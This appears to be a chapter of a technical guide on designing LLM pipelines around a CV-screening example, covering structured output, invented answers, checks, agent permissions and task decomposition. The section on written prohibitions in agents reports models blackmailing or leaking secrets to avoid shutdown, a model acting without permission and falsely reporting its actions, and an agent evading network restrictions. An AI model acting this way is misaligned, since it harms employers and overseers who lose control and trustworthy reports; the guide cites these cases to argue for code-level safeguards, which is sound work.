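The best-known objection to structured output is that it makes models reason worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found large drops on reasoning tasks when models had to answer in formats such as JSON. The order of the fields was part of the cause. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. On classification tasks, though, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

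The company dottxt, which develops constrained decoding software, replied that year that the comparison was unfair. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) later measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of blocking tokens. Across six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking lowered it by a further 1.6. In 42 of 72 comparisons, models were significantly more accurate when they answered freely and reformatted the answer in a second call than when they answered directly in the format. They were significantly less accurate in two.

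Three recent commercial models lost little or nothing from the request. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when the software also enforced the XML format. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which were valid XML. It did not have this problem with JSON.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable result in October 2026. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding matched or outperformed free generation across ten open-weight models. Most of the gain, which reached 17.4%, came from excluding impossible answers. When the task was to give the last letters of four names, for instance, the software allowed only four-letter strings.

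The two results differ partly because the studies scored malformed replies differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct answer as wrong if the program couldn't extract it from the reply, so preventing malformed replies raised accuracy. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from malformed replies, which removes most of that benefit. The stricter scoring suits a firm whose script discards any reply it cannot read. Neither result supports the original fear that blocking itself causes most of the damage, at least for the fairly simple forms in these tests.

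For the CV screen, the form should have a field for the relevant passage and the reasoning before the field for the decision. The code can also let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does this in a single call and adds 5 to 20 tokens.

### Required fields and invented answers

A form can also require information that the input doesn't contain. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. Any definite answer had to be invented. The table shows the share of responses that gave one.

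| Model | Free prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |

Haiku's zero and Opus's 13% had a drawback. Haiku refused to fill in the required form every time, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. A program that expects a form would treat those refusals as errors.

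GPT-5.5 behaved like the model in the CV example, and adding an "unclear" option solved the problem. Usman concludes more broadly that forms cause models to invent answers and that open-weight models ignore the "unclear" option. But eight of the nine open-weight models also invented a reaction at least 82% of the time in free prose, so the form was not the main cause for them. An "unclear" option helps a model that would otherwise have expressed doubt, but does little for one that would have answered confidently anyway. The builder can find out which kind the firm is using by asking the question in prose first.

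An instruction not to infer people's feelings did not reliably prevent invention when models had to fill in a form. In an earlier prose version of the task, the instruction cut invention from 39% to 4%. With the required form, it made no difference to four of six models, though there were only ten trials per model. A builder who tested an instruction on prose replies should test it again after introducing a form.

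Models sometimes overuse an option that lets them avoid answering. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems whose answer was always true or false. Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Offering an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead had much the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

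When the researchers removed the option to abstain and asked the abandoned questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered. But if a model solves a share $k$ of these questions and guesses the rest, then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.66$, so $k$ is only about a third. The models had a 34% chance of error on these questions, far above the 5% at which a referral became worthwhile in the earlier cost example. Many of the abstentions would therefore have been good decisions for the firm, even though they lowered the models' test scores.

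An "unclear" option also does not correct a bias between the remaining answers. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding such an option rarely shifted models' preferences among those answers by more than 5 percentage points.

Forms can also contain defaults that nobody notices. One prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting information from images, covers required fields whose value the model can't find. If such a field has a fixed list of values and no stated default, the model must enter the first value on the list. If a CV form had a required field for a qualification and listed "yes" before "no", this rule would make the model enter "yes" for candidates whose CVs didn't mention the qualification.

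### Checking a finished answer

Code is good at checking dates, totals and whether a quoted passage occurs in the CV, but worse at judging whether the passage answers the question. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) studied this with eight open-weight models and 558 real documents, including emails and job advertisements. The models had to list items such as the requests in an email, and some versions of the form set a minimum number of entries.

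Merely showing a minimum number of items in the form raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 55.4% when the document held fewer items than the minimum. One model, asked for at least three requests from an email that contained only one, added a sentence of explanation and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". About half of the added entries in the study were real text from the source but not the kind requested, so they would pass a check that they occur in the source.

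Other common remedies had faults too. When the software enforced the minimum, 90.1% of lists contained padding, and allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced this only to 51.0%. Telling the models that fewer items were fine removed the effect on average, but they then missed more of the real items. When a check fails, many programs send the error message back to the model and ask again. For Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the share of padded lists from 10.0% to 69.0%.

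The CV form therefore shouldn't demand three relevant qualifications when some applicants have only one. If a reply fails a check, the program should prompt the model again only when the model could fix the fault truthfully, as with a missing bracket. When the CV lacks the information, the program should send the case to a recruiter.

### Choosing the input and the model

Many systems use retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and inserts the relevant ones into the prompt, so the program controls what the model can take into account. When a model assesses a job candidate, leaving out a recruiter's approving note is safer than telling the model to ignore it, although other parts of the candidate's file may still hint at the recruiter's approval.

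Supplying the right text can matter more than any instruction about it. Usman also asked four commercial models to complete a form about a customer's phone call. With the transcript in the prompt, all four filled in every field correctly in all 20 trials. Without it, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood every time. Code can check for missing text before calling the model and, for example, send a job application with an empty CV file straight to a recruiter.

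Code also determines which model receives the call. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments, this choice influenced refusals far more than the system prompt did. The Claude models in the table above range from refusing the form to inventing answers in 90% of cases. Some applications send easy cases to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. If the program uses length to measure difficulty, two equally qualified applicants may face different standards because one wrote a longer CV. The builder should run the same test cases through every model the program might use.

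### Written prohibitions in agents

A model's mistakes do more harm when it can act. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as an email program or a database. The model only writes a request to use a tool, and the application's code carries it out. The code can therefore block the request, limit what it may contain or hold it until a person approves.

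In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models from several developers in simulated companies to test what agents do when their goals conflict with their employer's. Some models blackmailed people or leaked secrets when they could not otherwise reach their goals or avoid being shut down. Anthropic then added prohibitions to the system prompt, including "Do not jeopardize human safety" and a ban on using personal affairs as leverage. The Decoder reports that these instructions reduced the harmful behaviour but did not end it.

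The experiments were designed to be hard. According to Fortune, Anthropic stressed that they limited the models' choices and that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The results show that a clear prohibition can fail under pressure, but they don't measure how often one fails in ordinary office work.

Newer models do much better on these tests, mainly because of training. Anthropic later reported that training on a small set of conversations about ethical dilemmas reduced the rate of such behaviour to zero. That result covers the tested scenarios, and a subsequent post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other cases of agents acting against instructions, such as by altering records or hiding a code change.

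The most capable systems still have difficulty staying within limits. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. The tests do not show how the model would have responded to any particular written ban, but they are a reason not to rely on a written ban alone.

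In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it keep working when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at continuing through difficulty. The trade-off resembles a shift in criterion, since an agent that stops more readily will also stop when it should have continued. Permissions let a builder avoid some of this trade-off by allowing harmless actions and requiring approval only for risky ones. To guard against the model's false accounts of what it did, the application can log every tool call and show the recruiter that log instead of the model's summary.

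Even a low failure rate adds up when an agent has many chances to break a rule. If the chance of a violation is 0.1% on each of 1,000 independent occasions, the chance of at least one is 63%. Removing the agent's permission to delete records prevents deletion through that route, but other routes may remain. An agent that can run any command on the firm's server might delete the file that holds the records, so the account it uses should have read-only access to the database itself.

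Technical limits fail when their author overlooks a way around them. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, another OpenAI agent, running in an environment without internet access, found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot.

### Comparing the costs

Code suits a rule if a program can recognise every violation and even one violation would be serious. An instruction suits a rule that requires judgement, because a model can apply it to cases that nobody listed. For the CV screen, the choices might look like this.

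| Rule | Means of enforcement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only "yes", "no" or "refer" | Constrained decoding | None of the three is right |
| Never delete a record | Read-only database access | Another account has wider access |
| Disregard the recruiter's opinion | Leave the note out of the input | The CV file contains the same hint |
| Credit the same tasks in another industry | Instruction with examples | The model applies it unevenly |
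| Refer a required licence without an expiry date | Code, if the record has a date field | The CV gives the date indirectly |

Either code or the model could apply the last rule. Code will apply it to every applicant at almost no cost per case. But if an applicant writes that she renewed her forklift licence in March 2025 for five years, the date field will be empty and the program will refer her, although a model could have worked out from that sentence that the licence runs until March 2030. The firm can accept the extra referrals, or it can have the model work out the date and let the code check that the CV contains the sentence the model relied on. The second option would mean fewer needless referrals, but a mistake in the model's arithmetic could let an expired licence through.

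## Deciding whether to split a task into stages

If a model works out when a forklift licence expires and code then applies the firm's rule, the task already has two steps. A builder can also give each part of the judgement its own model call. Splitting a task lets the builder check the work between stages, but each extra stage can introduce errors.

### What each stage sees

The main forms of decomposition differ in how many calls they use and what text is in the model's context during each call.

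In step-by-step reasoning, also known as chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, all in one call. It has access to the whole prompt and everything it has written so far. In a variant, the model writes subquestions and answers them in turn, still in one call and with the same access.

Least-to-most prompting gives each subproblem its own call, starting with the easiest. Each call includes its subproblem and the earlier answers. In the CV screen, one call could list the applicant's jobs, the next could use that list to find the jobs that involved stock control, and the last could add up the years.

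Decomposed prompting sends each kind of subtask to a separate handler, which can be a model call with its own instructions or an ordinary program. Each handler receives only what its subtask requires, so the one for licences might get the licence section of the CV and today's date. *LEAD* (2026) describes an extreme version, atomic decomposition, in which each call receives only the current state of a problem and returns one move and the next state.

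A coordinator in a multi-agent system divides the task among the agents and combines their results. Each agent receives its assignment and whatever its own tools return. The coordinator receives the agents' reports but not necessarily the documents behind them.

A narrow view keeps distracting text away from a stage, though it can also keep out something the stage needs.

### Multiplying the stage success rates

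As with a list of instructions, the chance that all $n$ stages of a chain succeed is the product of their separate success rates $p_i$, provided that failures are independent:

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If each of five stages succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 77% of the time. To match a single call that is right 80% of the time, each stage needs a success rate of $0.8^{1/5}$, or about 95.6%. At 96% each, the chain would succeed 82% of the time. Small improvements in every stage can therefore determine whether splitting is worthwhile.

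Per-step accuracies also multiply in a single call, which has to get the same intermediate steps right within one output. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that the accuracy of long outputs also tends to decay exponentially. Splitting helps if separate calls improve accuracy on the individual steps by more than the hand-offs reduce it.

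Errors in different stages are rarely independent, so the chain's true success rate can be higher or lower than the product of the stages' success rates. If five stages at 95% all fail on the same CVs, perhaps because those CVs are badly scanned, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. If each stage fails on a different 5% of CVs, the chain succeeds only 75% of the time. Hand-offs between stages can lower the rate further by causing failures that don't appear when each stage is tested separately.

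A builder can avoid the independence assumption by measuring each stage's accuracy only on the cases that all earlier stages got right. The product of these accuracies is exactly the share of cases in which every stage was right. The final answer may be right slightly more often, since a later stage sometimes corrects an earlier mistake.

### Checking and retrying a stage

Splitting a task lets the builder keep the parts the model gets right. Suppose a task has two independent subproblems and the model solves each one 50% of the time. If it attempts the whole task four times, there is a 68% chance that at least one attempt gets both right. If it attempts each subproblem separately four times, there is an 88% chance that it gets at least one right answer to each.

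That gain depends on recognising the right answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that generates a result, checks it, keeps the first result that passes and tries again after a rejection. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the check rejects an attempt, and $w$ the probability that an attempt is wrong but passes. The error rate among accepted results is then

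$$\alpha = \frac{w}{1 - \rho}$$

The number of retries does not appear in this formula. Retrying makes it more likely that some result passes but does not make the accepted results more accurate.

In an invented example, a stage is right 80% of the time, and its check passes every right result and a quarter of the wrong ones. The check accepts 85% of attempts, and 5.9% of those are wrong. Without retries, five such stages would all be right 33% of the time. Unlimited retries would raise that to 74%, and only a better check or a better stage could raise it further.

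For $N$ stages and an acceptable failure probability $\delta$, Liu and colleagues show that a finite number of retries can guarantee success only if

$$\alpha < 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/N}$$

For five stages and a target of 80%, $\alpha$ must be below 4.4%, which is equivalent to the earlier requirement of 95.6% per stage. For 100 stages and a target of 95%, it must be below 0.05%. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which no later stage repairs a mistake.

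The experiments in the same work do not test this procedure. They paired unrelated mathematics problems and measured success on the second. Across four DeepSeek models, the success rate averaged 36.2% when the prompt contained nothing from the first problem, 57.2% when it contained the first answer, and 58.3% when it also contained the reasoning. Because the first answer was irrelevant to the second problem, the gain probably did not come from useful information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts also differed in their instructions, so the figures are poor evidence for reusing intermediate results.

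### Voting until one answer leads

If no program can check a stage's output, the builder can run the stage several times and take a vote among the answers. Meyerson and colleagues keep sampling until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other.

Suppose there are two candidate answers and each independent sample is right with probability $p$. A sequence of votes in which the right answer wins after $n$ wrong votes has probability $p^{n+k}(1-p)^n$. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^n(1-p)^{n+k}$. Whatever $n$ is, the right answer's win is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image, so the same ratio holds for the two outcomes overall:

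$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, gives the right one with probability $p$ on each independent run, and is sampled until one answer leads by $k$ votes. With $k = 3$, the right answer wins 99.9% of the time at $p = 0.9$ but only 23% of the time at $p = 0.4$. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already favours, so it reduces error that varies from run to run but strengthens a bias that the runs share.

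The length of the vote does not indicate which of these has happened. With $k = 3$, a vote takes 3.7 samples on average at $p = 0.9$. It takes 8.1 both at $p = 0.6$, where the right answer usually wins, and at $p = 0.4$, where it usually loses. A long vote shows the case is close, which is a good reason to refer it to a recruiter, but a short one may just mean the model is consistently wrong.

Voting can therefore raise the CV screen's overall accuracy while lowering it for some applicants. Suppose that a fifth of applicants are career changers, and that a single call is right 40% of the time for them and 90% of the time for everyone else. Overall accuracy is 80%. A vote with $k = 3$ raises it to 84%, but accuracy for career changers falls to 23%. A firm that looked only at overall accuracy would adopt the vote and treat career changers worse.

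With more than two possible answers, the right one can often win with less than half the votes, because the wrong votes may be split among several alternatives. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one, taking more samples from the same set-up won't correct the mistake, and the builder has to change the instruction, the input or the model.

### A puzzle with a million steps

Meyerson and colleagues combined voting with atomic decomposition to solve the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575, moves.

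Each call gave GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system voted with $k = 3$. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The choice of $k$, the required lead in votes, follows from the voting formula. If calls are wrong once in 1,000 moves, a million calls without a vote will almost certainly include a mistake. A lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three a 99.9% chance. These figures assume that errors are independent and that no move is unusually hard. This was not quite true, since one move needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

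The system also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. When the researchers repaired malformed replies instead, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would have been if errors were independent. A malformed reply was often a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong too. Constrained decoding would hide this sign, because it makes every reply well formed.

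Several features made the puzzle unusually suitable:

- The prompt supplied a strategy that works, so the model only had to carry it out.
- A short description of the disks contained everything the next call needed.
- The steps were alike, so a sample of them gave a good estimate of the error rate.
- Each step had one correct answer under the strategy, and code could count votes by exact matching.

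Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can execute a long procedure, and they leave open how well the approach extends to tasks in which the model must find the strategy itself. Extracting a date from a CV resembles a move in the puzzle, but much of CV screening does not, such as deciding whether hospital work is close enough to retail work.

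### Five tax decisions and four ways to divide them

An office task with real rules better shows what splitting does in practice. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 work out the value-added tax on 40 invented international and domestic sales. Each case needed five decisions: what kind of goods or services were sold, which country's rules applied, what the rate was, whether the sale was exempt, and whether the customer had to account for the tax instead of the supplier (the reverse charge). A rule-based program supplied the correct answers.

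Santos kept the five decisions, the tools and the checks the same and varied how many workers shared the decisions. Each worker was a separate model call with its own instructions and view of the case, and ordinary code coordinated them. With two workers, one handled the type of sale and the country, and the other handled the rest. With three, the type and the country also went to separate workers. Another condition used a single agent without the coordinating code. Each condition ran five times per case, for 200 runs in total.

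| Set-up | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Wrong first on country | Wrong first on rate | Wrong first on reverse charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no coordinator | 75.5% | 11,899 | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

The middle arrangements did best, but 40 cases are too few to be sure. Two workers were 11 points more accurate than one (95% confidence interval 1 to 21 points), but the difference was not significant after correction for the four planned comparisons. Santos also gave the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples, so that its token use came close to that of the two workers. It then scored 76.5%, and the remaining gap of 6.5 points might be due to chance.

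The last three columns count where each wrong run first went wrong. Five workers were much better than one at choosing the country and about equally good at deciding the reverse charge. Among runs with no earlier error, one worker got the reverse charge wrong in 33 of 177 (19%) and five workers in 39 of 193 (20%). Santos concludes that finer splitting moves errors from the choice of country to the reverse charge instead of removing them, but this is only partly right, because a run that gets the country right can still fail on the reverse charge.

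With two or three workers, the failure rate on the reverse charge was only about 10%, perhaps because the worker that made this decision had also set the rate and checked for an exemption. But these workers made mistakes about the rate that the single worker never made, so some of the error moved to that decision.

A builder can also use the conditional rates to decide which stage to improve. With five workers, the country was right in 97.0% of runs, the rate in 99.5% of those, and the reverse charge in 79.8% of the runs where country and rate were both right. Multiplied together, these give the overall 77%. Improving any stage other than the last would hardly have helped.

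Santos then tested what happens when a stage passes on a mistake, by replacing one decision in each case with a wrong but correctly formatted record. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker, 48.5 with two or three, and 46 with five. The format checks could not detect the false record, and later workers treated it as fact. The single agent's drop of 19.5 points is not comparable, because Santos inserted the false record after the agent had written the rest of its answer.

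When Santos tested breakdowns by forcing a timeout on the one-worker version and making it start again, accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, the highest in the experiment, at 2.9 times the usual number of tokens. He attributes the gain to repeated full attempts with checks between them. The finding was unplanned and the experiment small, but it suggests retrying the whole task, with a check between attempts, before splitting it into stages.

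### One agent or several

Agent developers disagree about whether to split tasks among agents. As Santos recounts, Anthropic reported that a research system with a lead agent and subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal benchmark, while the company Cognition argued that such systems are fragile because no agent has the full context. Both claims may be true, but for different tasks.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares a single agent with four arrangements of several agents on six kinds of task. In the independent arrangement, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs. In the centralised arrangement, a coordinator directed the agents, and in the decentralised arrangement, they debated with each other. The hybrid arrangement combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The tools and prompts were the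 same throughout, and each arrangement had a similar budget of steps. The table shows the change in average success relative to a single agent.

| Task | Worst arrangement | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | -35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | -11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | -19% | +2% |
| Software engineering | -15% | -2% |
| Planning in a game | -70% | -39% |

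The agents' logs help to explain the extremes. In financial analysis, several agents could search news and company filings at the same time, while a single agent worked through them one by one in little depth. In the game, a player makes objects from materials, and each action depends on the previous one. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object. In the centralised arrangement, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. Messages between the agents used up steps needed for the task.

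Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This figure is useful as a warning but poor as a cutoff, because the decentralised arrangement did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and the best arrangement gained little on web research, where the single agent succeeded only 32% of the time. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on unseen data, though it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

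They also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures are also easy to misread, because they estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not extra wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

The strongest models in the comparison were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models can do more in a single run, so some tasks that needed splitting in 2025 probably no longer do. The difference between parallel and sequential work is less likely to disappear, because it comes from the tasks.

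### Splitting and the reasons a model gives

A firm might split a task to see how the model reached its decision. However, the reasons stated in step-by-step reasoning may not be the ones that determined the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this on an early Claude model with 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They compared step-by-step reasoning, answering subquestions within one call, and answering subquestions in separate calls that did not show the original question. To see whether the model used its stated reasoning, they inserted mistakes into it and measured how often the final answer changed. To measure the influence of unstated reasons, they added misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion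 of a wrong answer, and recorded the drop in accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | -11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one call | 85.6% | 28.7% | -16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | -3.6 points |

When the model wrote out subquestions, its final answer depended more on its stated reasoning, even within one call. This protected the model from misleading cues only when the subquestions were answered in separate calls, apparently because those calls hid the cue rather than because of the format of the reasoning.

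The protection was incomplete because the original question, including the cue, was given to both the call that wrote the subquestions and the call that gave the final answer. Using separate calls also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 4.2 points. Assuming the averages in the table apply to the same mix of questions, separate calls would be more accurate overall only if more than about 55% of inputs contained a misleading cue. A firm may still accept this loss of accuracy, since errors that follow a recruiter's hint are worse than errors that affect applicants at random.

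These results come from one model in 2023, and developers have since trained models extensively to reason before they answer, so the percentages are out of date. However, a stage still cannot respond to a cue that is missing from its input.

### When to split

Splitting is most promising under the following conditions.

- **A program can check what a stage produces.** If the extraction stage has to quote the CV for every qualification, code can confirm that each quotation exists before scoring begins.
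- **A stage should not see part of the input.** A call that judges experience has no need for the applicant's name or a recruiter's remarks.
- **The parts do not depend on one another.** Several hundred CVs can go through separate calls at once, and a simple loop in code can manage them without a coordinating agent.
- **One step causes most of the failures.** If the single call mainly gets licence dates wrong, the builder can move the dates to their own stage and leave the rest together.

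There is little reason to split a judgement that depends on the whole CV, such as whether a varied career adds up to the required experience. There is even less reason if a single call already does well and nothing can check the intermediate results.

For the CV screen, these conditions support separating extraction from scoring, but not using a model call for ranking, since code can sort the scores without error.

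The builder should then compare the split version with a single call on the same labelled cases, allowing the single call a similar number of tokens and a checked retry. Santos estimates that confirming differences of the size he observed would take about 90 cases. If the split version is not clearly better on a test of that size, the single call is the safer choice, because it has fewer prompts to maintain and no hand-offs to go wrong.

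## Deciding what each stage passes on

In the split CV screen, the scoring stage receives a record of each applicant but not the CV. Suppose the record has a field for years of employment but none for the reasons for gaps. Two applicants have each worked for seven of the past ten years. One spent the remaining three caring for a parent, and under the firm's rules such a gap doesn't count against anyone. The other gives no reason for the gap. If their records are otherwise identical, the scoring stage receives the same text for both.

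Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two CVs and $e(x)$ for the record that the extraction stage makes from a CV. Since $e(x_1) = e(x_2)$,

$$p(\text{score} \mid e(x_1)) = p(\text{score} \mid e(x_2))$$

As in the earlier example of part-time jobs missing from the record, no instruction to the scoring stage can correct this, because the form has already determined part of the ranking. The firm can add the missing field or show a later stage the original input again, which is called re-grounding.

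### The cost of losing the original problem

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured what such hand-offs cost on mathematics problems. They ran each chain of model calls in two versions. In the strict version, every stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. In the full version, each stage also saw the original problem. The model, the stages, their prompts and the limit on output length stayed the same. The *decomposition tax* is the difference in accuracy:

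$$\text{tax} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{full}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{strict}}$$

The earlier comparison by Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed both the number of calls and the information each call received, so it could not isolate this drawback.

The experiments tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on two benchmarks. GSM-Hard is a harder version of a set of school word problems, and MATH-500 is a set of competition problems. Each comparison used the same 200 problems in both versions. In the main four-stage chain, the first call lists the quantities and the question, and a later call turns the list into arithmetic. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for the model with the largest tax and for the three newest models.

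| Model | Strict | Full | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

A stage can lose information that the next one needs. Suppose Anna is three years older than Ben, their ages add up to 27, and the task is to find Ben's age. A first stage that lists quantities may write "3 years; 27 years; find Ben's age". This leaves out that 3 is a difference and 27 a sum, so a second stage that sees only this list may divide 27 by 3 and answer 9 instead of 12.

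Gemma-3-12B's tax of 40.5 points was the largest in the 118 main comparisons. The average tax was 15.2 points when the first stage condensed the problem and 3.9 points when it restated the problem in prose. After correction for multiple testing, 70 of the 118 taxes remained statistically significant.

Re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the gap between a strict chain and a single call, but seldom closed it. In the main chain, the full version beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, so a single call is the better choice for such a task unless there is another reason to split it.

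### Other explanations for the tax

The full version gives each stage more text, which might help in itself. Bu and colleagues tested this on GSM-Hard with a placebo that replaced all but at most one of the problem's words with blanks. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as real re-grounding, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point on the three tested models. Random sampling doesn't explain the tax either. Qwen2.5-7B's tax on MATH-500 averaged 39.2 points over twenty sampled runs, compared with 38.0 at temperature 0.

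Showing half of the problem recovered almost none of the tax on all three models, although the researchers had predicted at least 30%. Showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. A builder who selects the relevant passages may do better, but these results are a reason to test any excerpt before relying on it.

The full version used a median of 17% more tokens, and nobody tested whether the strict version would catch up if it used those extra tokens for a second attempt. However, the measured difference between the versions may understate how much re-grounding can help. The prompts in the full version still told each stage that it did not have the original problem, even though the problem now appeared above them. An accurate prompt might have recovered more.

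### Telling the extraction stage what to keep

The cheapest remedy is to rewrite the instruction of the stage that condenses. In a three-stage chain, Bu and colleagues varied whether the first stage had to keep only the quantities and the question, or also "every relationship stated between them". They also varied whether it wrote a list or prose. These are the taxes for Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in percentage points:

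| | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Adding the clause to the list instruction cut the tax from 36.5 to 7.0 points. It also lowered the tax for list output on all nine models tested on MATH-500 and on three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Gemma-3-12B is again an extreme case. Judging by the averages over the nine models, the clause reduces the tax by about 12 points for lists and less than 1 for prose, so it matters mainly where the format has removed the connections between items.

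The original instruction was also a poor fit for MATH-500. When the researchers removed the mathematical vocabulary from the three-stage prompts, the loss from passing on condensed lists fell by between 11.5 and 35 points for each of the seven models that had shown a loss. Many competition problems contain more than "numerical quantities", and a stage that looks for numbers will probably omit the rest. In a four-stage chain, the same rewording made no such difference for four of five models.

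CV forms encourage the same mistake. "Years of employment: 7" gives a number without showing what it relates to. The entry "2019 to 2022, stock control in a hospital pharmacy; 2022 to 2025, no employment, caring for a parent" takes up little more space and keeps the dates, tasks and reasons connected.

### Which stage should see the original again

If only one stage can see the original problem, it may be better to choose the stage that solves it than an earlier one, even though later stages depend on earlier ones. Bu and colleagues tested a chain in which the first stage restated the problem in prose, the second condensed it to a list and the third solved it. Showing the original to the solving stage worked better than showing it to the condensing stage on all seven models and both benchmarks. For Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing it to every stage gained 25.0 points, showing it to only the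 solving stage gained 23.5, and showing it to only the condensing stage lost 2.5.

This makes sense because the condensing stage already had a good restatement, and its prompt still told it to discard most of what it read. On MATH-500, giving that stage the problem again scored 0.5 to 7 points lower than doing nothing on all seven models. When the loss came at the first hand-off instead, the two later stages benefited about equally, although the researchers had predicted a larger benefit for the earlier one.

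Re-grounding can also reintroduce information that the builder split the task to hide, such as the applicant's name and the recruiter's remarks, so the firm should use a copy of the CV that omits it.

### Predictions that failed, and how far the results reach

Bu and colleagues tried to predict from the prompts alone which stage would lose the most accuracy. Their rule was that a stage receiving a condensed hand-off loses accuracy if it must output an expression at once, but not if it may reason step by step. Before testing the rule, they fixed seven predictions, four of which distinguished it from a simpler rival. The rule was wrong on three of those four, and the fourth was void. In one new chain, restoring the problem to Gemma-3-12B gained 46.0 points at the stage that could reason and 9.0 at the stage that could not. The order was the same on the other three models. Builders therefore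 have to measure each stage, because nobody yet has a reliable rule for predicting which one will lose the most accuracy.

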